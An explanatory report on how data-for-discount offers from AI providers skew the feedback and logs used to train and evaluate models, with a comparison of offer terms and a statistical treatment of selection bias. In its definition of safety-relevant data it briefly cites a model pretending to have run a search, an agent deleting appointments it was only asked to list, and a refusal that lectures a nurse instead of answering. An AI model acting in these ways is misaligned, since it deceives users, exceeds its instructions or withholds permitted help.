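# Selection bias in AI feedback data collected in exchange for free or discounted service

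## How user feedback reaches an AI model, and how selection enters

AI companies learn from their users, and some give free or discounted service to customers who let the company use their conversations or who rate the model's answers (a data-for-service offer). The people and organisations who accept (the contributors) may differ from those who refuse in ways that affect what the company wants to measure, such as how often its model gives dangerous advice. If so, the company will draw wrong conclusions from the data, an error statisticians call selection bias. No published study appears to compare customers who accepted an AI company's data-sharing discount with customers who turned it down, so much of the evidence comes from similar cases, such as drivers who let an insurer monitor them for a lower premium.

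A small software firm might have two products that run on the same AI model, which it rents from a provider through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. One product is a chatbot about old films, and the other answers patients' questions about their medicines. The provider offers free usage on any traffic the firm agrees to share. The owner turns sharing on for the film chatbot but leaves it off for the medical product because patients expect confidentiality. As a result, the provider receives thousands of conversations about films from this firm and none about drug doses.

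Under the terms in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, an account's owner can choose which projects to share. Only shared traffic earns free usage, and customers should not share anything sensitive or confidential. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to track complimentary tokens?*, one poster suggests sharing every project to get the most free usage, except those for applications whose users have been promised that their data won't be used for training.

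### Ratings and logs

The provider receives two kinds of material. Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a vote between two answers or a written complaint. Shared logs are the prompts, outputs and session records that pass to the provider without any judgement attached. A log from the film bot contains the question and the answer, but a person or another model still has to work out whether the answer was good.

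Ratings and conversation logs overlap in practice. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates a response with a thumbs up or down, the company may train on the entire conversation. The conversations collected this way are the ones that moved the user to click, so they are an unusual sample of what that person does with the model.

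Logs can also contain judgements that users didn't submit as feedback. A user who types "no, I meant the 1950 version" gives the provider information about the previous answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies this kind of feedback in ordinary chat records. It takes no extra effort from the user, but the provider has to infer what the user thought.

Safety-relevant data is any log or feedback that reveals a harmful request, a harmful output, a wrongful refusal, deception, or an agent exceeding its instructions. A user who asks how to poison a relative has made a harmful request, and an answer that tells a patient to take twice the safe dose is a harmful output. A refusal is wrongful when, for example, a nurse asks which dose is dangerous and gets a lecture instead of a number. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams,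 Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) documents a case of deception in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and one exceeds its instructions if the firm asks it to list duplicate appointments and it deletes them.

In the invented firm, nearly all of these would turn up in the medical product.

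### What the provider does with the data

The best-known use of feedback is training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had only continued text, to follow instructions. Hired workers first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Workers then ranked several of its outputs for the same prompt, and a separate model, called a reward model, learned from those rankings to score outputs by predicting which ones a person would prefer. GPT-3 then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human judges for far more answers than they could read, so training passes any errors in its predictions of their preferences on to GPT-3.

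People supplied both the prompts and the rankings in that process, and selection can enter through either. The prompts came mostly from customers trying out models in OpenAI's web-based Playground. Ouyang and colleagues used no data from customers who were running the API in production. A team of about 40 contractors did the rankings, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people". A company can also use ratings from its own users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Providers can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on conversations, for instance by having it imitate the good ones.

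Providers also train classifiers, models that label a message or an exchange as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) tells users that sharing their chats will make the company's detection systems more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Both improvements require examples, and the second requires harmless conversations that look harmful. A classifier trained without examples of pharmacists discussing lethal doses may well learn to treat the phrase "lethal dose" as a sign of harm.

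Providers can also use past conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave before they release it. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI delete the old model's last reply from each conversation, have the new model write a fresh one, and count the bad replies. Their conversations come from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data. They exclude business and API traffic, among other things, and say that their estimates best represent "this filtered slice of production traffic". These users received no discount for their data, but the same caution would apply at least as strongly to data that customers had traded for free usage.

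A skewed sample harms some of these uses more than others. It directly biases counts, because they are meant to measure proportions. A classifier can often still work well when the proportions are wrong, as long as its training data includes enough of every kind of conversation. The effect on a reward model depends largely on whose judgements are missing and whether those people would have disagreed with the ones who stayed.

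### What makes a sample biased

Selection bias arises when the chance of being in the data is related to the quantity being measured. This chance, called the participation probability, is how likely a given user, project or conversation is to enter the data under a given offer. A low participation probability does not by itself cause bias. If the firm's owner had tossed a coin to decide whether to share each conversation, the provider would have lost about half the data but still had an accurate picture of both products. The bias arises because the medical conversations, where a mistake is more likely or more serious, have no chance of entering the data.

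The same data can therefore be biased for one purpose and fine for another. The film bot's logs might give a good estimate of how often the model makes spelling mistakes, if it spells equally well on every subject.

A provider can sometimes correct a skewed sample by using known characteristics of its customers. Suppose it knows which customers make medical products, and a few of them share data. If these firms see failures about as often as the medical firms that don't share, the provider can give their data more weight to represent the rest.

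That repair fails when the data are missing not at random, meaning that whether the provider observes a value depends on the value itself, even among cases that match on everything the provider knows. For example, two medical firms of the same size, in the same country and with similar patients, may look identical to the provider. One has seen its product give an alarming answer and, fearing a lawsuit, has switched sharing off. The other has had no such incident and leaves sharing on. The provider sees only the second firm's data, takes it as typical of both, and finds nothing in the shared logs to correct that impression.

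### Where conversations drop out

A conversation has to pass several filters before it can teach a provider anything, and different people control them.

Selection begins with who uses the service. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Societal Biases in Language Generation* that a system which serves a group badly tends to drive that group away. In their example, an educational chatbot responds more negatively on topics about one ethnic group, and members of that group stop using it. The people with the most to report have therefore left before anyone offers them a discount. Feedback also misses people who never used the service. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) point out in *Constraining Participation* that a person has to use ChatGPT to give feedback through its buttons, so someone harmed by an answer that another person requested cannot report it that way.

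The provider decides which users are eligible for the offer. It may exclude customers with zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. These customers often have the strictest duties towards the people they serve, and they would be excluded even if they wanted the free usage.

An eligible customer may then accept or decline. In a business account, the person who decides is usually not the person who writes the prompts. The film bot's owner, for example, may enroll ten thousand users with a single click. Users therefore join in groups, and a provider's million logs may result from the decisions of only a few hundred people.

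A customer that accepts the offer need not share all its traffic, and the invented firm shares only half. A provider that looked only at its list of participating customers would see this firm, which has a medical product, and might wrongly conclude that its data covered medical customers.

Explicit feedback passes through one more filter than shared logs do, because users must choose to give it. In a 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and that some people who had given no feedback did not know they could. They warn that their respondents do not represent ChatGPT users in general. Feedback also depends on the type of conversation. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats copying an answer as a sign of approval. People may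 copy a good answer to a factual question, but they seldom copy anything from open-ended chat, even when they are satisfied, so a lack of feedback is poor evidence of dislike.

These filters compound, so a conversation that any one of them always excludes never reaches the dataset. They can also bias the data in opposite directions. Leaving out the medical product makes the model look safer than it is, while a feedback button used mostly by annoyed users makes it look worse than it is. These biases don't necessarily cancel out.

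Providers can also see some conversations that users haven't agreed to share. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that by default it generates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use and keeps them for up to 30 days, whether or not the customer shares data for training. For its consumer products, Anthropic lists conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy among its sources of training data, and Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that the company may process flagged chats even after a user opts out. A provider may therefore learn of a request for help with a poisoning even if the user never agreed to share it. But monitoring flags the kinds of problem it was built to detect, and it could easily miss a wrong dose given in a calm and helpful tone. Selection probably hides failures of that kind from the provider more than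 any others.

### Two errors that resemble selection

People who know they are being recorded may act differently. If the film bot's users read a notice about data sharing and stop asking crude questions, the logs will understate how often people would otherwise ask them. This behaviour change under observation is separate from selection, which affects who contributes. If the provider made sharing compulsory for every customer and nobody left, selection at the acceptance stage would disappear, but the users would still avoid crude questions.

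Feedback can also be careless or dishonest. A user clicks the wrong thumb icon or votes down a correct answer because it was unwelcome, or a developer runs junk prompts through a shared project to use up the free allowance. Researchers disagree about how much this kind of noise spoils the signal. Liu and colleagues report mixed results when they train on feedback found in chat logs. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that such feedback is more useful than it looks, and they blame the automated judges that researchers use to evaluate it. This dispute is about the quality of the feedback collected, but selection also affects whose feedback is missing, so a dataset in which every rating is sincere and correct could still include no patients.

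### Why more data does not cure it

Collecting more feedback reduces the effect of carelessness, since random errors in both directions tend to average out, but it does not correct selection bias. Suppose, for illustration, that the model fails in 2 of every 1,000 film conversations and 20 of every 1,000 medical ones, and that the two products have equal traffic. The true failure rate across the firm is then 11 in 1,000.

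With 1,000 film logs, the provider might see anywhere from zero to about five failures, and would rightly treat its estimate as rough. With a million, it could estimate the rate precisely, at about 2 in 1,000, but this would still be less than a fifth of the true rate. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from both products would usually contain between 5 and 17 failures, giving a rough estimate that is still much better than the one from a million film logs.

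Collecting more data does help detect rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of one million. They can treat coverage as largely a matter of sample size because they assume their conversations are representative of the use they want to predict, and they say their forecasts hold only for the mix of traffic they sampled. Conversations with the film bot would not meet that condition for the medical product, however many were collected.

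## What AI companies offer in exchange for data, and who is excluded

The owner of the invented firm could keep the medical product out of the data because the terms of the offer allowed it. The terms of every data-for-service offer determine which customers can take part, what they can share and how much they gain, so a reader can often tell from them which conversations will be scarce. The reader can't tell how scarce they will be, and the companies don't appear to publish how many customers accept or who those customers are.

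### What a contributor receives

OpenAI began giving free tokens in exchange for shared API traffic in December 2024. (A token is a chunk of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word.) OpenAI first told customers on its forum that the offer would end on February 28, 2025, and then moved the date to April 30. In *Good News! Extended*, OpenAI replaced the end date with a promise of 30 days' notice.

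By September 2026 a contributor could get up to 1 million free tokens a day on OpenAI's larger models and 10 million on its smaller ones. Customers in usage tiers 1 and 2, who are the newest or lowest-spending, got 250,000 and 2.5 million.

Because of these caps, the offer saves small customers a much larger share of their bill than it saves large ones. A hobbyist who uses 200,000 tokens a day on a large model pays nothing, while a company that uses 50 million still pays for 49 million, a saving of 2%. Yet OpenAI receives all the traffic from a shared project, including the part it charges for, so this company would hand over fifty tokens for every free one. It could get the same saving by moving about a million tokens a day into one shared project and keeping the rest private, which would let it choose which 2% of its traffic OpenAI saw.

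The billing rule also favours short requests. If a request would take the day's total past the allowance, OpenAI charges for the whole request. In OpenAI's example, a customer who has used 975,000 tokens of a 1 million token allowance sends a request of 30,000 and pays for all 30,000. A request of 260,000 tokens to a large model, such as a long contract with questions about it, is never free for a tier 1 customer because it exceeds the daily allowance by itself.

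Anthropic's Development Partner Program collects sessions from Claude Code, a tool in which the Claude model reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. In exchange, members got 30% off input tokens on the Sonnet models and 6% off on Opus 4 through July 31, 2025, according to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*. Because Sonnet's list price was $3 per million input tokens and Opus 4's was $15, both discounts came to $0.90 per million. For text that the model had already stored and was rereading, which makes up much of a long coding session, the discount was nine cents per million. The discount didn't cover the text that Claude wrote.

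The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* does not include a discount. Organisations that join on these terms get only the prospect of a better product, and they may well differ from those that joined for the earlier 30% discount. Anyone comparing sessions from the two periods would have to account for that possible difference.

In April 2025, the AI company xAI gave a flat $150 a month in API credits to each team that shared its requests (*Free Credits*, 2025). OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, takes 1% off all usage for customers who let it use their prompts and responses. A developer with a monthly bill of $150 would have paid xAI nothing, but would save only $1.50 at OpenRouter. A company that spends $100,000 a month would have saved $150 at xAI, but would save $1,000 at OpenRouter.

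xAI's offer may no longer exist. The company now trades as SpaceXSI, and SpaceXSI's *Security*, a help page updated in October 2026, rules out training on API data without the customer's explicit permission and contains nothing about credits. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit training on business customers' content "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings". That wording would permit a similar offer but isn't evidence of one.

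### Customers who cannot join

OpenAI doesn't let Enterprise customers share API traffic, and customers with zero data retention can't use any of its sharing settings. Other organisations can share, but only some of them earn free tokens for it. OpenAI doesn't publish the criteria, and owners find out whether they qualify on their settings page. On OpenAI's forum, one customer in tier 4 complained that friends who used the API more, and others who used it much less, had received the offer. An outside researcher therefore can't tell whether a type of customer is missing from the data because it declined the free tokens or because OpenAI never offered them. Contributors also need a positive account balance to use the tokens, which excludes anyone who can't pay.

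Anthropic's programme is closed to customers with zero data retention and, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, to those who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex cloud services. Organisations that pay by invoice can't join from their settings page and must ask their account executive whether they qualify. Large organisations often pay by invoice and buy software through a cloud provider they already use, so these rules probably exclude banks, hospitals and government agencies more often than two-person start-ups. An AI error in a hospital can do more damage than one in a start-up's prototype.

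xAI excluded teams based in the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or the United Kingdom. It also required a team to have spent at least $5 before enrolling, which would have kept out some people who wanted only the credits.

### What contributors leave out

A customer that joins may still hold back its most informative traffic, sometimes because the provider asks it to. OpenAI tells contributors to leave out sensitive or confidential material and makes them confirm that they have permission to share what they send. If everyone obeyed, the data would include no patients asking about their own prescriptions and no lawyers asking about a client's case. Some customers will ignore or forget the instruction, so the sensitive conversations that do arrive will come mostly from less careful customers, whose products may also have weaker safeguards. If so, the data would contain too few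 medical conversations and would make them seem to go wrong more often than they do.

OpenAI's free tokens don't cover tool use. It is unclear from the terms whether this excludes only the fees for OpenAI's own tools, such as web search, or every token in a request that involves a tool. Either way, the rule weakens the incentive to share agents, because they rely on tools. OpenAI still receives an agent's traffic if the agent runs in a shared project. But an owner who starts by sharing the projects that save the most money might share a film chatbot and never share an agent that manages the firm's calendar. OpenAI would then see fewer cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

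A separate setting covers evaluations and fine-tuning. Evaluations are tests that a customer writes to check the model on its own tasks, and OpenAI processes up to seven runs a week for free for customers who share them. Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own material. Customers who share reinforcement fine-tuning jobs, in which scores guide the training much as a reward model's scores do, pay less to use the resulting models. OpenAI can learn from shared tests what a customer counts as a good answer, which it can't learn from ordinary logs. But only customers with the skill and time to write tests can share them, and the tests cover only problems those customers thought of. The terms for this setting exclude zero-data-retention customers but don't mention Enterprise customers, so an Enterprise customer may be able to share its tests even though it can't share its traffic.

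Anthropic's programme has nearly the opposite gap because it takes only Claude Code sessions. These show a model acting on real files, where it might delete something it was told to keep, but they include almost no conversations about medicines or loneliness. An administrator enrols the whole organisation at once, and Anthropic says all members will be informed. Programmers who don't want their sessions recorded can't opt out individually under these terms, but they can take some of their questions to another tool.

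### Free plans that share data by default

With the offers above, a customer has to turn sharing on. On several free plans it is on from the start.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) allow the company to use prompts and responses from its unpaid tier to improve its products and machine learning. Human reviewers may read this data after Google disconnects it from the user's account. Google tells users not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information. The terms exempt users in certain countries but give others no way to opt out while staying on the unpaid tier. To keep Google from using their prompts and responses to improve its products, these developers have to use a project with an active billing account.

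The contributors are therefore mostly people whose projects aren't yet worth paying for. Many of their prompts will be tests that developers typed themselves. If the film chatbot started on the unpaid tier and became popular, it would probably outgrow the free quota and move to a paid project. Google would then stop receiving the chatbot's conversations just as large numbers of real users arrived.

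Google applies its paid-tier privacy terms to all use, including free use, in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Developers anywhere must use paid services for applications they offer to people in those countries. Together, these rules exclude European developers from the data, along with Europeans who use applications built elsewhere. Google also prohibits using the Gemini API for medical advice or in applications that under-18s are likely to use. Those bans cover paying customers too, so the invented firm couldn't run its medical product on Gemini.

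The French company Mistral AI has published conflicting terms. It says in *Do you use my user data to train my artificial intelligence models* that it may train on data from the free mode of its developer platform, though users can opt out at any time. *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used* explains how to opt out on the free Experiment plan and says customers on the paid Scale plan are opted out by default. But in *Privacy*, the company says it doesn't train on data sent through its API. One of these pages may be out of date.

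Mistral also offers experimental "labs" models, which are available only to commercial customers. It may train on those customers' use of the models even if they have opted out elsewhere, unless they have zero data retention, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. A company that refuses to share its ordinary traffic could therefore still contribute data if its engineers try a labs model.

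Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained its models on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless the user opts out. Users who opt out keep all their features, so this isn't strictly an exchange of data for service. People may contribute because they didn't notice the setting or didn't mind it, and experiments on defaults suggest that many leave such settings alone. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Data policies*, users on free and paid consumer plans had from August 28 to October 8, 2025 to choose whether the company could train on their chats, and their choice didn't affect the price.

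GitHub leaves out its Business and Enterprise plans and any code repository that an enterprise owns. It also leaves out students and teachers who get the Pro plan free, as heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports. People who pay for Pro, however, contribute data by default.

Employers and universities can further limit the data AI companies collect, even when their staff would be willing to share it. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

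### Ratings and complaints

One of the earliest offers was a feedback contest for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released as a free research preview on November 30, 2022. OpenAI invited users to report problematic answers, and contest entrants could win up to $500 in API credits. The company said it was especially interested in harmful outputs that could occur in ordinary use and in risks it hadn't thought of.

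The contest's prize was worth most to people who already wanted to build something with OpenAI's models. Because entrants were looking for failures, their reports could reveal new types of harm but couldn't show how common each type was. The later discounts, by contrast, are the same for a dull conversation as for an alarming one. Researchers have also offered free access in return for data, for example through the chatbot used to collect the WildChat dataset and the voting site Arena.

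Providers now collect most ratings without paying for them. In the Playground, OpenAI adds a thumbs-down button if the organisation's owner turns feedback on, but the terms don't mention a thumbs-up button. A developer who clicks thumbs-down can send OpenAI the conversation so far, including any files. These reports can help OpenAI find bad answers, but OpenAI can't calculate a failure rate from them without a count of the good answers.

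As with ChatGPT, a rating can override an opt-out at Mistral AI, but only if the user adds a comment. This applies to every plan, including those that companies buy for their staff.

Claude Code sometimes asks programmers how a session is going. Anthropic says it records only the rating from this question. A second question may ask for permission to upload the session transcript, which the company keeps for up to six months. Anthropic says it cannot train its models on the survey answers or the shared transcripts. So if mostly frustrated programmers answered, they wouldn't directly skew Claude's training, but they could mislead Anthropic about how satisfied its users are.

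By default, the survey also runs for customers on Bedrock and Vertex, whom the Development Partner Program excludes. If Anthropic receives their ratings, it could compare satisfaction between members and customers who can't join. It would have trouble explaining any difference, because it wouldn't have the non-members' sessions, except those that individual users agreed to upload. OpenRouter also has limited data on non-contributors. It sorts a small sample of prompts by category and, for customers who haven't agreed to share, keeps the category without linking it to an account. OpenRouter could use these categories to check whether contributors ask about different subjects from everyone else, but not whether they get worse answers.

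### The terms compared

| Offer | What the customer gets | What the provider takes | Who cannot contribute | Default | Can the customer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API traffic (September 2026) | Up to 11 million free tokens a day, or 2.75 million in tiers 1 and 2 | Prompts and outputs from shared projects | Enterprise and zero-data-retention customers, among others | Off | Can stop at any time; no stated right to delete past data |
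| OpenAI, evaluations and fine-tuning (September 2026) | Seven free evaluation runs a week; cheaper use of models from shared reinforcement fine-tuning | Tests and fine-tuning data | Zero-data-retention customers, among others | Off | Can stop at any time; no stated right to delete past data |
| Anthropic, Development Partner Program | 30% or 6% off input tokens until July 31, 2025; no discount in November 2026 | Claude Code sessions | Zero-data-retention, Bedrock and Vertex customers | Off | Can leave; Anthropic keeps past data for up to two years |
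| Google, unpaid Gemini API (March 2026) | Free quota | Prompts, files and responses | Paid projects; users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | On | Can move to a paid project; no stated right to delete past data |
| xAI (April 2025) | $150 a month in credits | API requests | Teams that had spent under $5; teams in the European Economic Area and the UK | Off | No |
| OpenRouter (November 2026) | 1% off all usage | Prompts and responses | No stated exclusions | Off | Customer controls the setting; no stated right to delete past data |
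| Mistral AI, free developer plan | Free use | Prompts and outputs, though one Mistral page contradicts this | Scale customers are out by default | On | Can opt out at any time |
| GitHub, individual Copilot plans (April 2026) | Nothing extra | Prompts, suggestions, surrounding code and ratings | Business and Enterprise customers; students and teachers with free Pro | On | Can opt out; no stated right to delete past data |

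Customers need more trust to accept an offer they can't reverse than one they can try for a week. Under xAI's terms, an enrolled team could never opt out, although the same customer could create another team and keep that one private. A cautious company could have shared data from a team set up for experiments and kept its real product in a private team. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, organisations could leave but couldn't delete what they had already shared. Such conditions probably put off customers who expect their work to become more sensitive later, even if it isn't sensitive when they are asked to share it.

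### Legal limits on paying for privacy

Some laws limit how much more a company can charge people for keeping their data private. The California Consumer Privacy Act allows a business to offer a different price in return for personal information, but only if the difference is reasonably related to what the data is worth to the business. The person must opt in and can withdraw at any time. State regulations also require the business to give a good-faith estimate of the data's value and explain the calculation.

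This limits the discount, so a company can't keep raising its offer until the most reluctant Californians accept, unless their data is worth that much to the company. But the Act protects individuals, and most of the offers above are made to organisations. It could still matter for a freelance developer, or for end users whose personal details appear in a customer's logs.

In the European Union, the dispute has been about "consent or pay" services, which let people choose between agreeing to the use of their data and paying a fee. EU law requires consent to be freely given. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice said that users who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", which companies took as support for charging. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, was stricter. It concluded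 in April 2024 that large online platforms will in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if their only alternative to behavioural advertising is a paid version, and urged them to consider a free version without such advertising. A year later, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over its consent-or-pay model under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act.

All of this concerned advertising, and it is unsettled how it applies to a discount for AI training data. A provider might also argue that it has a legitimate interest in training on the data and doesn't need consent, though people would then have a right to object. Google and xAI don't explain in their terms why they treat Europe differently, but legal caution is a likely reason. If so, European privacy rules have kept Europeans out of some of the data that providers learn from. A provider with no data from European contributors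 can't correct for this by giving them more weight.

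## How the size of a discount changes who contributes

Customers who qualify for an offer still have to decide whether to accept it. Economists model them as weighing the discount against the drawbacks of sharing their data. In this model, a provider can raise its discount and collect nearly twice as much data, yet end up with a worse estimate of how often its AI fails.

### The decision to share

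Suppose a provider offers the film chatbot's owner a discount worth $100 a month. To take it, the owner would have to rewrite the privacy notice and answer a few complaints, and might also dislike the idea of strangers reading the conversations. An owner who puts the total cost at $60 accepts, and one who puts it at $150 refuses. Economists use the term "willingness to accept" for the lowest payment or discount a person would take for given data.

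The provider can't see an individual owner's cost of sharing data. If that cost is below $100 for 40% of film projects, a film project has a 40% chance of participating at a $100 discount. Raising the discount to $200 adds the projects with costs between $100 and $200. In this model nobody drops out, because an owner who would share for $100 would also share for $200. The effect on the data therefore depends on which projects have costs between the old and new discounts.

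Customers with large bills gain more from a percentage discount, so they may accept one despite having a higher cost of sharing.

### From participation to bias

Let p be the probability that a project participates and y its failure rate, and assume that all projects have equal traffic. The true failure rate is then E[y], the average over all the provider's projects, including those that don't share data. E[p] is the average participation probability.

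A project with a participation probability of 0.4 adds, on average, 0.4 of a project to the data and 0.4 times its failure rate to the failures. Over a large number of projects, the contributors' failure rate is therefore close to E[py] / E[p]. Subtracting the true rate gives the bias:

E[py] / E[p] − E[y] = (E[py] − E[p]E[y]) / E[p] = Cov(p, y) / E[p]

The last step uses the definition of covariance. The covariance is negative when projects that fail more often are less likely to share, which makes the contributors' average failure rate too low. If failure and sharing are unrelated, the covariance and the bias are both zero. For a given covariance, the bias grows as participation falls, because the formula divides the covariance by E[p].

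A hypothetical provider has 1,000 projects. Of these, 700 cover subjects of low sensitivity, like the film chatbot, and the model fails in 1% of conversations. The other 300 cover highly sensitive subjects, like the medical product, and the model fails in 5%. The true failure rate is 2.2%.

With a small discount, 40% of the low-sensitivity owners and 5% of the high-sensitivity owners contribute, so the provider receives data from 280 low-sensitivity projects and 15 high-sensitivity ones. The failure rate in the data is (280 × 1% + 15 × 5%) / 295, or 1.20%, which is about one percentage point below the 2.2% rate across all projects. The covariance formula gives the same bias. E[py] is 0.00355, E[p]E[y] is 0.295 × 0.022 = 0.00649, and the difference divided by 0.295 is about −0.01.

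The provider then doubles its discount, with two possible results:

| Offer | Low-sensitivity projects that share | High-sensitivity projects that share | Share of all traffic collected | Failure rate in the data (true rate 2.20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small discount | 40% | 5% | 29.5% | 1.20% |
| Larger discount, both groups respond | 80% | 40% | 68% | 1.71% |
| Larger discount, only the low-sensitivity group responds | 80% | 5% | 57.5% | 1.10% |

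The larger discount might attract both groups if many of the medical firms had refused the small one only because it wouldn't pay for a lawyer to check the terms. If they had refused because they had promised their patients confidentiality, the larger discount might not persuade any of them. The provider would then nearly double its data by adding film chatbots and similar products, and its estimate would get worse.

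### When a larger discount helps

Raising the discount moves the measured failure rate towards the rate among the projects it adds. When both groups respond, it adds 280 low-sensitivity and 105 high-sensitivity projects with a combined failure rate of 2.09%, so the measured rate rises. When only the low-sensitivity group responds, the added projects all have a 1% failure rate, so the measured rate falls.

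In this example, the larger discount reduces the bias only if it increases participation by a larger factor among high-sensitivity projects than among low-sensitivity ones, at least until both groups participate at the same rate. Low-sensitivity participation doubles from 40% to 80%, so high-sensitivity participation must rise from 5% to above 10%. If it rose to 8%, the provider would have 60% more high-sensitivity data than before, but its estimate would still fall slightly, to 1.16%.

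Once all 700 low-sensitivity projects have joined, any further newcomers must be high-sensitivity, and the bias shrinks. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, describe the same two effects among consumers who sell personal data. Collecting more data can worsen the bias by adding people like those already in the sample, or reduce it by reaching people who were missing. They find that the second effect tends to outweigh the first when a large percentage of people share.

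A larger discount can remove the bias only if the missing people would accept some amount. If 95% of the high-sensitivity owners would refuse any sum, the measured rate stays at 1.08% once everyone else has joined, however much the provider offers.

A provider can also attract contributors without paying more, for example by switching sharing on by default, but this could make the sample less representative. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's example, poorer consumers ask less for their data and are also more easily swayed by how a company presents the choice. The presentation that collects the most data would then add to an existing surplus of poorer contributors. If all the contributors were already poor, however, the same presentation couldn't make the sample more lopsided and might bring in some richer people.

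Changing the discount also makes it harder to compare models over time. Suppose the provider doubles its discount in the month it releases a new model, and the new model fails as often as the old one. If only the low-sensitivity group responds, the measured failure rate falls by 8%, which looks like an improvement. If both groups respond, the measured rate rises by 42%, and the provider might withdraw a model that is no worse than its predecessor.

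### Why the people with most to hide sometimes share

In the example, projects that fail more often are less likely to share data, but in other cases they can be more likely to share. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2021) separates two costs of sharing that help explain why. Intrinsic preference is a dislike of disclosure itself, like the discomfort of having a stranger read a harmless diary. Instrumental preference is the loss a person expects from what the data would reveal, as when a reckless driver expects a higher insurance premium. In Lin's model, a person shares if the payment exceeds the two costs combined.

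People with the most damaging data usually refuse to share it because they fear what it would reveal. If that fear were the only reason to refuse, the provider could treat a refusal as a sign of trouble, which is the reasoning behind the saying that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. But a dislike of disclosure itself can weaken or reverse this pattern, because the people who feel it most strongly may have the least to hide.

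For example, a careful medical firm has a reliable product, but it would need a $300 discount to overcome its owner's dislike of sharing. A careless competitor would need $120, with $20 to overcome its dislike of sharing and $100 to overcome its fear of exposure. At a discount of $150, the provider gets only the careless firm's data and overestimates how often medical products fail. If the careful firm needed only $50, a discount of $100 would attract only that firm, and the provider would underestimate how often they fail.

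Lin found both patterns in an experiment in which people chose whether to share survey answers. When a company paid more for signs that someone was a likely customer, people with little intention of buying tended not to reveal this, as expected if they feared exposure. But people with high incomes tended to withhold their income, even though revealing it would have earned them more.

Lin's model describes consumers, and a company may not have feelings about privacy. The closest thing a company has to an intrinsic cost is probably a promise of confidentiality, which covers routine and alarming conversations equally.

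Shared data could understate or overstate the rate of misuse. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users asks for help with crime, and 30% of ordinary users share their data. If people who misuse the service fear a ban or a police report, perhaps only 5% of them share, and the measured rate is about a sixth of the true rate. But someone running a phishing operation from throwaway accounts may badly want free tokens and not much mind being recorded. If 90% of misusers share, the measured rate is about three times the true rate.

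The size of the discount could determine whether a provider underestimates or overestimates misuse. Credits of $2 a month may be too small to justify opening a false account, while credits of $150 a month might be enough. A provider that raised its offer from $2 to $150 could therefore go from underestimating misuse to overestimating it, even if its customers as a whole behaved the same way as before.

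Providers have some control over misusers' fear of exposure, because it depends on what providers do with the data. A provider might attract more misusers by promising not to use shared logs to punish users, if misusers believed the promise. Monitoring unshared traffic for abuse may also make misusers more willing to share, since they could still be caught if they turned down the free tokens.

### How much information a large biased sample contains

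The covariance formula uses probabilities, so it describes what happens on average. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact version for the data that someone actually collects. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces p with R, which is 1 for each item in the data and 0 for each item outside it. The average of R is f, the fraction of the population collected, and its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so dividing by f gives:

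error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across the population. The square root gets smaller as the provider collects data from a larger fraction of the population. Meng calls ρ, the correlation between being in the data and having a high value, the data defect correlation. The identity holds however people came to be in the sample, as long as the recorded values are accurate.

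Meng then asks how large a simple random sample would have the same typical error. For a large population, this effective sample size is approximately:

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Suppose the provider in the example handles 10 million conversations and counts each as a failure or a success. With the small discount, it collects 2.95 million logs, and the correlation ρ is about −0.044. Even though this correlation is small, an estimate of the failure rate from those logs is only about as accurate as one from 217 conversations chosen at random.

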